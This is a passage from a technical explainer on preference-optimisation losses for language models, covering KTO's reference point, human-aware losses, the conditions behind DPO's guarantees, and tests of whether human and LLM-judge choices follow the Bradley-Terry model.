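[r(x, y) − average reward of the policy's responses to x] / β

In the example with responses A, B and C, the optimal policy's average reward is 1.35 and its KL divergence is 0.323. C has a log-ratio of 0.973, so its gain is 0.973 − 0.323 = 0.65, which equals the amount by which its reward of 2 exceeds the average. A gain would then mean that a response is better than what the model usually writes, which is a natural reading of a reference point.

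KTO doesn't compute this quantity, however. Sampling new responses from the policy at every step would be slow, so the program uses responses already in the batch, the small group of examples it processes together. It pairs prompts with responses that belong to other prompts, averages the m resulting log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero:

ẑ₀ = max(0, (1/m) Σ log [π_θ(y_j|x_i) / π_ref(y_j|x_i)]), with i ≠ j

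Every example in the batch shares this estimate. It averages how much training has changed the probability of mismatched responses, such as a soup recipe as the answer to a question about tax law. This average can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is, so the program needs the floor at zero. When training has made mismatched responses less probable on average, the reference point is zero, and a response counts as a gain if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference policy does.

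The estimate is biased, and Ethayarajh and colleagues regard the bias as desirable. They cite the availability heuristic, Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 finding that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They argue that a rater would compare a response to others they had recently judged, whether or not those were sensible answers to the current prompt. Raters may well do this, but a training batch is a poor record of what a rater recently judged, because it mixes examples from many raters in an order none of them saw. Saving computation is reason enough to use the estimate, and the psychological argument adds little.

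Sharing the estimate also means that log Z(x) no longer cancels as it did above, because this term differs between prompts and the whole batch uses one estimate. DPO avoids this problem by always comparing two responses to the same prompt.

KTO treats the reference point as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the loss penalizes raising the probability of every response only once the program re-estimates the reference point.

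### The loss on two responses

With r for the implied reward, the full loss is

L_KTO = E[ λ_y − v(x, y) ]

v(x, y) = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if y is desirable

v(x, y) = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if y is undesirable

Here λ_y is whichever of the two weights matches the label. Outside v, it only keeps the loss from being negative. Before training, r and z₀ are both zero, so every example has a loss of 0.5 under the default weights.

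Suppose that partway through training the program computes four mismatched log-ratios of 3, −1, 5 and 1, so ẑ₀ is their average, 2. The batch contains a desirable response of 200 tokens with an implied reward of 12. This means the response has become about 160,000 times more probable, which requires an increase of only about 6 per cent in the probability of each token. With β = 0.1, the response's value is σ(0.1 × (12 − 2)) = σ(1) = 0.731, and its loss is 0.269.

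The batch also contains an undesirable response with an implied reward of 7. Training has made this response more probable too, when it should have made it less probable. Its value is σ(0.1 × (2 − 7)) = σ(−0.5) = 0.378, and its loss is 0.622. Both responses are still on the steep part of the curve, so the push is 79 per cent of the maximum on the desirable one and 94 per cent on the undesirable one.

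Setting λ_U to 2.25 would multiply the undesirable response's loss and push by 2.25 and leave the desirable response's unchanged. If the mismatched log-ratios had averaged −2 instead of 2, the floor would have set the reference point to zero. The desirable response would then have a loss of 0.231 and the undesirable one 0.668, even though neither response's own probability had changed.

### Human-aware losses

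KTO belongs to a broader family of losses that Ethayarajh and colleagues define and call human-aware losses (HALOs). The name is an analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, which engineers design around the limits of a computer. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't mean that a simple formula is fully aware of human behaviour.

The definition starts from an implied reward r, the log-ratio multiplied by a positive factor that may depend on the response. It then takes a distribution Q over responses, whose average implied reward serves as the reference point, and a value function v that never decreases. The human value of a response is

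v( r(x, y) − E_Q[r(x, y′)] )

A loss is human-aware if it equals the average of this value over the data, with each example's value given a plus or minus sign, plus a constant. For KTO, v is the weighted logistic function, Q is the current policy, and the sign is minus for desirable responses and plus for undesirable ones.

The published definition also required v to be concave for gains, which gives diminishing sensitivity to them. It did not require this for losses, because a minority of people are risk-averse about losses too. In a later revision of the proof, Ethayarajh and colleagues require only that v never decreases.

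"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" proves that DPO is a human-aware loss by treating the rejected response as part of the prompt. The distribution Q then puts all its probability on the rejected response, so the reference point is that response's implied reward. The formula becomes exactly the DPO loss when the positive factor is β, the value function is log σ and the sign is negative. The proof therefore only relabels the parts of DPO.

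Under this relabelling, the slope of log σ at a distance t below the reference point is e^t times its slope at the same distance above. DPO is therefore loss-averse in Tversky and Kahneman's sense at every distance, and its ratio exceeds their median of 2.25 once t is above about 0.81. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss without reference to loss aversion. KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues designed around prospect theory, has a ratio of exactly 1 by default.

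The other membership proof concerns PPO-Clip, the form of PPO common in RLHF. For each token, PPO-Clip divides the token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the previous one. It multiplies this ratio by the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better the token is than the policy's usual choice. Once the ratio has moved too far from 1 in the favourable direction, moving it further adds nothing to the objective. The ratio is the exponential of the implied reward, so it increases with that reward. Clipping can stop the increase but not reverse it, so the clipped ratio supplies a value function.

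PPO-Clip has no baseline like KTO's reference point, so the proof needs a distribution Q that makes the reference point zero. The average log-ratio is zero or positive over tokens sampled from the current policy, and zero or negative over tokens sampled from the previous one, so some mixture of the two policies must average zero. If the averages are 0.3 and −0.2, the mixture is 40 per cent current policy and 60 per cent previous policy. The proof is valid, but the only reason to choose this mixture is that it makes the reference point zero, and no one proposes that people judge text against it.

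The value function in this proof also fails the published requirement of concavity. It is exponential, so until the clip takes effect, each additional nat of gain is worth more than the last. Tversky and Kahneman found the opposite, but PPO-Clip still qualifies under the revised condition.

Because the definition leaves so much freedom in v and Q, the family includes losses unrelated to prospect theory, such as that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which minimises −log π_θ(y|x) on good responses. Subtracting the same quantity for the frozen reference policy changes this loss by a constant, which doesn't affect training, and makes it equal to minus the implied reward. The loss then meets the definition if v(z) = z, every example gets a minus sign, and Q is a mixture of the two policies that sets the reference point to zero, as in the PPO-Clip proof. It also meets the original concavity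 requirement, because a straight line counts as concave.

Ethayarajh and colleagues don't count conditional SFT, a close relative of this method, as a human-aware loss. Conditional SFT marks each training response as good or bad and asks for a good one at the time of use. They exclude it because its loss doesn't contain the reference policy's probabilities and, they argue, no reference point can supply them. However, subtracting a constant supplies them without changing what the model learns. Plain imitation also has an equivalent form that is a human-aware loss, which weakens their suggestion that DPO outperforms plain imitation partly because DPO is a human-aware loss.

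## What does DPO's derivation guarantee, and under which conditions?

Under ideal conditions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss also maximises the RLHF objective. But no real training run meets these conditions exactly, and what goes wrong depends on which condition fails.

### What unlimited data would recover

Suppose people prefer one response to another with probability p, and the model predicts q. The expected DPO loss on this pair is

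−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = p. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. Some reasonable-looking losses aren't. If the penalty were simply the distance between the prediction and the label (1 or 0), the best prediction for a 60 per cent preference would be 100 per cent. Under DPO's loss the best prediction is 60 per cent, and predicting 80 per cent costs an extra 0.105 on average. This extra cost is the KL divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities.

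Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the loss over a whole dataset equals a constant plus the average of these KL divergences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Therefore, if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can express them, a policy with the lowest possible loss must predict the right probability for every pair in the data.

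In DPO's derivation, correct preference probabilities give correct reward differences, which determine the optimal policy if comparisons link all the responses to a prompt. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, state as a proposition that the RLHF objective and the DPO loss have the same optimal policy when Bradley-Terry holds.

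If raters compare A with B and C with D, but no comparison links the two pairs, the loss doesn't depend on how the policy divides its probability between the pairs. In real data, raters compare only a few of the possible responses to a prompt, so almost all responses are unlinked. The probabilities the policy gives those responses depend on how the network generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover.

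Bradley-Terry can hold even for data in which nobody chose between the responses. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it holds whenever the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two fixed distributions, p₊ and p₋. The score of a response is then log [p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)]. The Olmo 3 pairs built from a strong and a weak model roughly fit this description. The strong model's response is always labeled as preferred, but either model could have written either text. Given only the two texts, the probability that the first came from the strong model is therefore below one, so with unlimited data DPO would have a finite target. If the reference policy were identical to the weak model and β were 1, the optimal policy would be the strong model itself, and DPO's guarantee would amount to successful imitation of that model.

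### From a low loss to correct predictions

An actual policy has a loss somewhat above the minimum. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, relate this excess to what they call contextual preference accuracy. This is the share of people's choices that the implied rewards predict correctly, with half credit for ties. If P is the policy's accuracy, L is its loss, and P* and L* are the best values that any predictor could reach, then

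P* − P ≤ √2 · √(L − L*)

A policy whose loss is within 0.005 of the minimum is therefore at most 10 percentage points less accurate than the best predictor. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 2 points, the loss must be within 0.0002 of the minimum. The inequality is a standard property of the logistic loss, as Wills and colleagues acknowledge, and it can be very loose. In the example where people prefer C to A 88 per cent of the time, the untrained policy is 38 points short of the best accuracy, while the bound is 81 points. Developers also don't know the minimum loss, L*, because it depends on how divided people are about each pair.

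L* is the lowest loss any predictor could achieve, including predictors that no network of the given size could compute. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, instead compare a model with the best model of the same kind, and prove that no useful bound exists for a broad class of models. Their proof uses two nearly synonymous responses to which every model in the class must give almost equal scores. A model that gives all responses the same score then has nearly the lowest loss in the class. Another model in the class ranks the pair correctly, but this one does not, because Mohri and Zhong count a tie as a choice of whichever response comes first.

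This doesn't contradict the bound of Wills and colleagues. If people always prefer the same one of the two responses, L* is zero and a model that gives both responses equal scores has an excess loss of 0.693, at which their bound allows any accuracy. The negative result also depends on a limit to how far any model in the class can separate the two responses. There is no such limit if a network can rank them correctly and scale up its scores freely. Mistakes between near-synonyms matter little in any case. Mohri and Zhong's proposed remedy takes this into account by requiring a margin that grows with the difference in meaning. It outperformed DPO in their experiments on two preference datasets.

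Even perfect accuracy wouldn't show that the model writes better text. A pair counts as correct if training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. Suppose both responses start with a probability of one in a thousand, and training lowers the preferred response's probability to one in a million and the rejected response's to one in a billion. The pair still counts as correct, although the model now almost never writes either response, and accuracy doesn't measure what it writes instead. Wills and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

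### One label per pair

Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, which can't show how divided people are. If people prefer a response 80 per cent of the time, the correct score gap is log 4, or about 1.39. But three raters will unanimously choose that response about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. When the labels are unanimous, the loss on the pair keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it.

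Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the KL penalty then no longer affects where the optimum lies, because in the limit the rejected response has a probability of zero whatever the value of β. With the true 80 per cent preference, β would matter, because the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the preferred response by 4 at β = 1 and by about a million at β = 0.1.

RLHF trains its reward model with the same loss, so in principle it has the same problem. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite and lets the KL penalty work as intended in the second stage. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. A developer can stop DPO early, but the resulting policy then depends on when training stops, and the theorem applies only to the policy that minimises the loss.

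Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is an alternative to DPO. It belongs to a family of objectives that maximise the average of Ψ(p), minus a KL penalty, where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from the data and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, this is the RLHF objective. The log-odds has no upper limit, so raising p from 99 to 99.6 per cent counts for about as much as raising it from 50 to 73 per cent. IPO uses p itself, which can't exceed one.

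The resulting loss on a pair is

(h − 1/(2τ))²

where h is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, and τ plays the part of β. At τ = 0.1, the target for h is 5 nats, even with a single label. If 80 of 100 raters prefer the same response, the loss is lowest at the average of the opposing targets, 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 nats. DPO with β = 0.1 would aim for 13.9 nats.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's expected loss has exactly one minimum among policies that can produce the same responses as the data, and that the policy at this minimum maximises the objective they started from. They don't assume Bradley-Terry or any other model of choice, so the guarantee doesn't require the loss to be a likelihood. The guarantee concerns average win rates against the responses in the data, which is a different goal from maximising a Bradley-Terry reward.

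*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the finite target doesn't require a squared loss. IPO in effect treats each label as less than certain, and DPO can do the same. For example, conservative DPO can label the preferred response 0.9 instead of 1 and the rejected one 0.1 instead of 0, which gives the DPO loss a finite target too.

A finite minimum doesn't always lead to a better model. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with IPO and with DPO, then tested both models on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a fixed set. The IPO model had a win rate of 21.5 per cent and the DPO model 24.6 per cent.

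### Does the equivalence need a good reference policy?

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation contains a hidden assumption that the RLHF-optimal policy always favours the preferred response. They make this assumption an explicit condition for DPO and RLHF to be equivalent. According to their theorem, if the reference policy is bad enough to violate this condition, the two methods optimise "fundamentally different objectives".

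A small example can test this. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a short one and a long one. People prefer the short one 60 per cent of the time, but the reference policy gives it a probability of only 0.2. The short answer's reward exceeds the long one's by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by the exponential of this gap divided by β:

(0.2/0.8) × 1.5^(1/β)

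At β = 1, the odds of the short answer are 0.375, so its probability is about 0.27. The optimal policy usually gives the answer that people like less, which violates the condition. If Yang and colleagues are right, DPO should have a different optimum here. The table gives the DPO loss, calculated with the true 60 per cent preference, and the RLHF objective, with the long answer's reward set to zero.

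| Probability of the short answer | DPO loss | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (reference) | 0.693 | 0.081 |
| 0.27 | 0.673 | 0.095 |
| 0.50 | 0.778 | −0.020 |
| 0.60 | 0.871 | −0.139 |

The same policy is best in both columns. At 0.27, the difference between the two log-ratios is 0.405, and the logistic function of 0.405 is 0.6, which is exactly the true preference. DPO reaches the RLHF optimum, including the bias that comes from the reference policy.

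The theorem fails because its proof switches between two kinds of data. Yang and colleagues show that the methods agree when the condition holds by using the true choice probabilities, so the less popular response sometimes wins. But their proof that the methods disagree when it fails assumes that the preferred response always wins. Then widening the gap always lowers the DPO loss, so the RLHF optimum can't minimise it, however good the reference policy is. The disagreement comes from these one-sided labels, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already identified as a problem. Yang and colleagues also accept in an appendix that the substitution in DPO's derivation works whichever response the optimal policy favours.

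They are right that a developer may not want this optimum. One remedy is to lower β. The short answer's probability passes one half once β is below about 0.29, and it reaches 0.94 at β = 0.1. Another remedy is to change the objective, as Yang and colleagues do in Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a reward for making preferred responses more probable than rejected ones.

They report that their condition fails for 45.5 per cent of pairs when Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the reference and β is 0.1. This figure is hard to interpret. The difference between the reference's log-probabilities for the two responses in a pair has a standard deviation of 47 nats, and a difference in length alone can produce gaps of that size. The average reward gap in the calculation is only 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry would mean that people choose the preferred response 50.5 per cent of the time,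 so the rewards were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. The figure mostly shows that the reference gives the preferred response a lower probability than the other response in nearly half of the pairs.

The experiments suggest that a bad reference policy hurts DPO. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the reference on rejected responses from 20 per cent of the data, then trained on the rest. DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 16.8 per cent and CPO's was 22.5 per cent. But this experiment compared only DPO and CPO, and supporting the theorem would require showing that RLHF does better than DPO from the same bad reference.

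### A policy that cannot express the reward

A real network can't represent every distribution, so it may be unable to express the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then learns the closest reward function the network can express, measured by the same weighted average of KL divergences as in the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues. If the network can express the true reward, the weights make no difference, because every divergence can be zero. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the developer compared.

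Their example has a fair response with a reward of 1, a good one with a reward of 2 and a poor one with a reward of 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Making the fair response more probable therefore makes the good one less probable. The reference policy has θ = 0. Gopalan and colleagues prove their result for large β, but the example is small enough to calculate directly at β = 1:

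| How θ is chosen | θ | Fair | Good | Poor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons fair against poor | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three comparisons | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| RLHF objective with the true rewards | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

When most comparisons are between the fair and the poor response, DPO correctly learns that people prefer the fair one 73 per cent of the time. The policy can express this preference only by raising θ, which makes the best response rare and leaves the policy worse than before training. The data are unlimited and follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so more or better labels wouldn't help. If its reward model is accurate, RLHF avoids the problem because it learns the rewards separately and then searches for the best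 policy the network can express.

A language model has billions of parameters and can fit the pairs in a typical dataset far more closely than this policy can. The example proves that DPO can fail in this way but doesn't show how often it does. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO as a remedy. It adds an adjustable offset to the score of each training response, and a penalty steers the offsets towards changes in reward that wouldn't alter the RLHF optimum. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model answered 25.4 per cent correctly before this training, 27.1 per cent after DPO, 31.7 per cent after IPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's large improvement doesn't establish that DPO scored lower because of limited expressiveness, since the offsets could also compensate for errors in the labels.

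### When both responses lose probability

During DPO training, the preferred response often becomes less probable along with the rejected one. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Asadi and colleagues trace it to a simple count: each pair gives the loss one equation for two unknown probabilities. In their example, the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, and the loss is lowest when the first is 20 times the second. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet this requirement, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints the last number as 0.0002, which would make the ratio 5.)

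It can be right for the preferred response's probability to fall. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, people prefer B to A 73 per cent of the time, yet the optimal policy makes both less probable than the reference does, because C is better than either. Comparisons with C determine where the lost probability should go in that example, but when a prompt has only one pair, it can go to any text, including nonsense.

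Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, locate the missing constraint by splitting the loss in two. For a pair with score gap u and true preference p, the expected loss equals

(½ − p) u + KL(½ ‖ σ(u)) + log 2

The first term favours a wider gap if people prefer the first response, and the second penalises any change from the reference model in the two responses' relative probability. The second term contains no labels, so a training program could in principle compute it for every pair of possible responses. DPO computes it only for the labelled pairs, so the loss doesn't constrain how probable those responses are relative to anything else the model might write.

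Guo and colleagues prove that applying the penalty to all pairs removes the ambiguity, as long as an optimum exists. The ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability is then the same for all unlabelled responses. Responses that do better than average in the data have a higher ratio, and those that do worse have a lower one.

The full penalty has far too many terms to compute, so PRO treats all the unlabelled responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. The first term also reduces to a separate signal for each response, so PRO can use binary feedback as well as pairs. In the PRO paper's experiments, the method performed about as well with 100 undesirable examples for every desirable one as with balanced data.

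### Over-optimisation

Lowering the DPO loss can make the model's text worse even before the loss reaches its minimum. This over-optimisation happens because DPO treats its reward estimates as equally reliable everywhere, including where there is little data. By chance, some responses will have estimated rewards that are too high, and training shifts the policy towards them.

Theorists describe the risk of poor data coverage with a concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more often a policy produces certain responses than they appear in the data. DPO's guarantees depend on this coefficient for every policy the model could represent. If one of those policies produces text of a kind missing from the data, the guarantee can become worthless. Pessimistic methods, which penalize uncertain responses, need good coverage only of the policy they are trying to match.

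Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO required the developer to know the distribution that generated the data, or at least to have a policy that resembles it. This is often unrealistic. For example, UltraFeedback contains responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*.

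Their method, PEPO, splits the data into parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It takes the lowest probability that any policy gives each response, then rescales these values to sum to one. Suppose two policies give three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Leaving aside a correction for each prompt, the lowest values are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which become 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14 after rescaling. The third response, which is much more likely under the second policy than the first, would have a probability of 0.25 under a simple average.

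PEPO can sample from this combined distribution without computing it for every response. It draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest value any policy gives that response, divided by the value from the policy that produced it. In the example, it would accept about 70 per cent of responses. When the policies disagree more, it rejects more responses and takes longer to produce an answer.

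Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs coverage of only a single policy. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a finite set of prompts and responses. It also assumes a separate adjustable probability for each prompt-response pair, so it doesn't extend to neural networks. In their experiments, PEPO still improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and performed well on one with 34 billion.

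## Do human comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model?

DPO's guarantee holds only if people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers can't observe the scores in that model, but they can check a relation that the scores imply between the choice probabilities for any three responses. In the largest test so far, human votes followed this relation closely for unrelated chatbots and departed from it for related ones.

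### Adding log-odds around a triangle

The Bradley-Terry model requires odds to multiply, so log-odds must add up. For any responses A, B and C

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) = log-odds(A over C)

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70 per cent of the time. This ordering is consistent, but no three Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these choices. A 70 per cent preference has log-odds of 0.847, and the model adds the log-odds of A over B to those of B over C. It therefore requires log-odds of 1.695 for A over C, which is a preference of about 84.5 per cent.

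Additivity is therefore a stronger condition than transitivity, which only requires that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most prefer A to C. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that transitivity is necessary and sufficient for some reward function to rank every pair as the majority does. A cycle of majority preferences would refute Bradley-Terry, but preferences without cycles can still violate it.

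Wills and colleagues measure the size of the violation by adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The sum is zero under Bradley-Terry and 0.847 in the example. The triangle-curl is the average of this sum squared, taken over random sets of three responses, and it is zero exactly when preferences follow the model.

A larger network can't remove this error, because a network of any size gives each response a single score, and the score differences around a triangle of three responses always sum to zero. DPO's scaled log-ratios are scores of this kind. In the example, if each pair is equally common in the data, the best possible scores predict preferences of 64, 64 and 76 per cent, and the loss stays 0.0084 above what exact predictions would give. Wills and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently flexible network, the unavoidable excess loss is at most about a twenty-fourth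 of the triangle-curl. They also prove a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, provided that the human and predicted probabilities all stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. The excess loss doesn't always cause wrong rankings. In the example, the best scores still put A first and C last.

Pukdee and colleagues show that if a dataset's winners and losers are drawn independently, its preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Conversely, for any preferences that follow the model, some dataset with independent winners and losers reproduces them. For example, suppose people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1. Drawing winners with probabilities 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and losers with equal probabilities, gives the same odds. Real winners and losers may not be independent, since a rater sees both responses before choosing. Their preferences still follow the model if an independent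 process could have produced them, but no such process could produce a 70 to 30 split in all three comparisons among A, B and C.

Ordinary preference data can't reveal such a violation. A test needs many judgements of all three pairs, but each response typically appears in only one comparison, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*.

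### Transitivity in choices between gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tested the weaker condition, transitivity, by asking eight people to choose between pairs drawn from five gambles. The chance of winning rose slightly from one gamble to the next, from 7/24 to 11/24 overall, while the prize fell from $5 to $4. Many participants ignored the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize, but took the better chance when comparing the two extremes, which completed a cycle. Tversky had selected the eight from a group of 18 because a preliminary session suggested that they were prone to such choices, so the experiment shows that cycles are possible but not that they are common.

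In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They argued that much of this evidence is compatible with people who always have a consistent ranking but sometimes change it. Suppose a person's ranking is equally likely to be A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B on any occasion. This person chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, although no single ranking contains a cycle.

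Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, applied this distinction to a brain-imaging study in which some participants had been labelled intransitive. They objected that the study's index of intransitivity had no basis in a model of choice, and reclassified the participants using two established criteria. The first is whether changing but consistent rankings could explain the choices, and the second is whether the majority choices are transitive. Only the second bears on Bradley-Terry, which rules out cycles of majority choices whatever their cause. A participant's choices can therefore come from consistent rankings and still violate the model.

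Most studies also can't confirm transitivity, because they assume that it holds and look for evidence against it. A small study will usually find none. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes that transitivity fails until the data show otherwise. If people chose each side of the 70 per cent triangle in exactly 70 per cent of comparisons, Toyoda's test would confirm transitivity at the 5 per cent level after 26 comparisons per pair. Showing that the same choices violate additivity would take roughly 77 comparisons per pair, by a standard approximation.

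### Human votes on chatbots

The best human data on language models come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Sun and colleagues note that the average model there had taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million of these votes on 129 models to test additivity. For each pair of models, they compared the log-odds in head-to-head votes with those implied by each model's results against shared opponents.

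For unrelated models, the slope of the direct log-odds against the log-odds implied by the scores was 0.99, close to the 1 that Bradley-Terry requires. The slope was 1.28 for different versions of one model, 1.23 for different sizes within one generation, and 1.10 for other models from the same laboratory. People therefore chose more decisively between related models than the scores predict. For example, the scores implied that Llama 3 70B would beat Llama 3 8B 60.3 per cent of the time, but it won 64.7 per cent of 7,797 votes.

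Bakshi and colleagues then fitted the scores together with a multiplier on the log-odds for each type of relationship:

| Relationship | Multiplier | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one laboratory | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70 per cent preference into 76 per cent. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave similar multipliers, though with more uncertainty. The models' release dates don't seem to explain the effect, because unrelated models released within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

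One explanation is that the fluctuating impressions in the random-utility account aren't independent for related models. Someone who happens to dislike one model's style today will probably dislike its sibling's too, and these shared fluctuations cancel when the two are compared. If ρ is the correlation between two models' fluctuations and unrelated models have none, the log-odds grow by a factor of about

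1/√(1 − ρ)

A multiplier of 1.37 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. Bakshi and colleagues found some direct support in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated several answers shown on one screen. After adjustment, ratings of answers from two versions of a model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for answers from unrelated models.

Xing (2026) looked for violations in Chatbot Arena without sorting the models into families, in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning no set of scores could represent it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small. After a correction for noise, the best Bradley-Terry scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison, roughly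 a ninth of the loss in the 70 per cent triangle.

These violations are consistent with Xing's theory of limited attention, but Xing acknowledges that they don't establish it, because averaging over prompts and raters can also produce cycles. The theory implies that people are less decisive when a difference is hard to see, but Bakshi and colleagues point out that they observed the opposite for near-copies. Ties may explain part of the conflict. Voters called a tie in 44 per cent of comparisons between versions of one model and 35 per cent of those between unrelated models. Removing ties leaves the voters who noticed a difference. When Bakshi and colleagues instead counted each tie as half a win for each side, the multiplier for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.19. Raters who must choose one response might therefore violate additivity less.

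These tests concern whole models, averaged over prompts and voters, whereas DPO scores a single response to a single prompt. There is little evidence at that level. In a dataset of human judgements of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs written by the same model, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.24, but the training part of the dataset didn't show the effect on its own. If the effect is real, DPO's single β is wrong for some pairs, because two samples from one policy are also near-copies.

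Agreement between raters can't show whether comparisons follow Bradley-Terry either. In the human evaluation by Rafailov and colleagues, two people agreed on 65 per cent of comparisons. This would happen if, in every pair, 77 per cent of people preferred the same response, or if people were unanimous on 30 per cent of pairs and chose at random on the rest. Both patterns can fit Bradley-Terry or violate it, depending on which responses the pairs have in common.

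### What people score, and whether instructions change it

Other researchers keep the logistic function but question what the scores represent. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle in a delivery game. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. People might instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that is closer to the best possible play. A driver who starts next to the destination and dawdles may collect more reward than one who starts far away and drives perfectly, but has more regret. Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did.

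When DPO compares two complete responses to the same prompt, the reward and regret accounts predict the same choices. Both responses have the same starting point, so the best achievable result is the same for both and cancels from the difference in regret. The accounts differ for fragments of responses, or for clips that begin in different situations.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues later tested whether people can learn to choose as a model assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), they showed participants the quantities in the model, trained them to follow it, or changed the wording of the question. All three interventions had significant effects, so how well a choice model fits depends partly on how researchers collect the data. For text, however, no one can show raters the true reward, and training them to follow a rule could replace the judgement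 that developers wanted to learn.

### Language models as judges

Evidence about LLM judges is separate from evidence about people, but it matters for preference data that LLMs label. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that whether a judge's choices are transitive depends on how researchers obtain them. It also notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists for comparison.

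LLM judges also let researchers test Luce's axiom, which says that adding or removing an option leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Chatbot Arena can't test this because it always shows two answers. Bakshi and colleagues gave four LLM judges sets of three answers and replaced an unrelated answer with a near-copy of one of the others. Contrary to the axiom, the near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, which raised the log-odds of the uncopied answer over the copied one by 0.10 across prompts (interval 0.05 to 0.16). When they compared choices within each prompt, the shift was only 0.03, and its interval included zero. Much of the violation may therefore come from averaging over prompts on which related models do well or badly together.

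### Pooling people who differ

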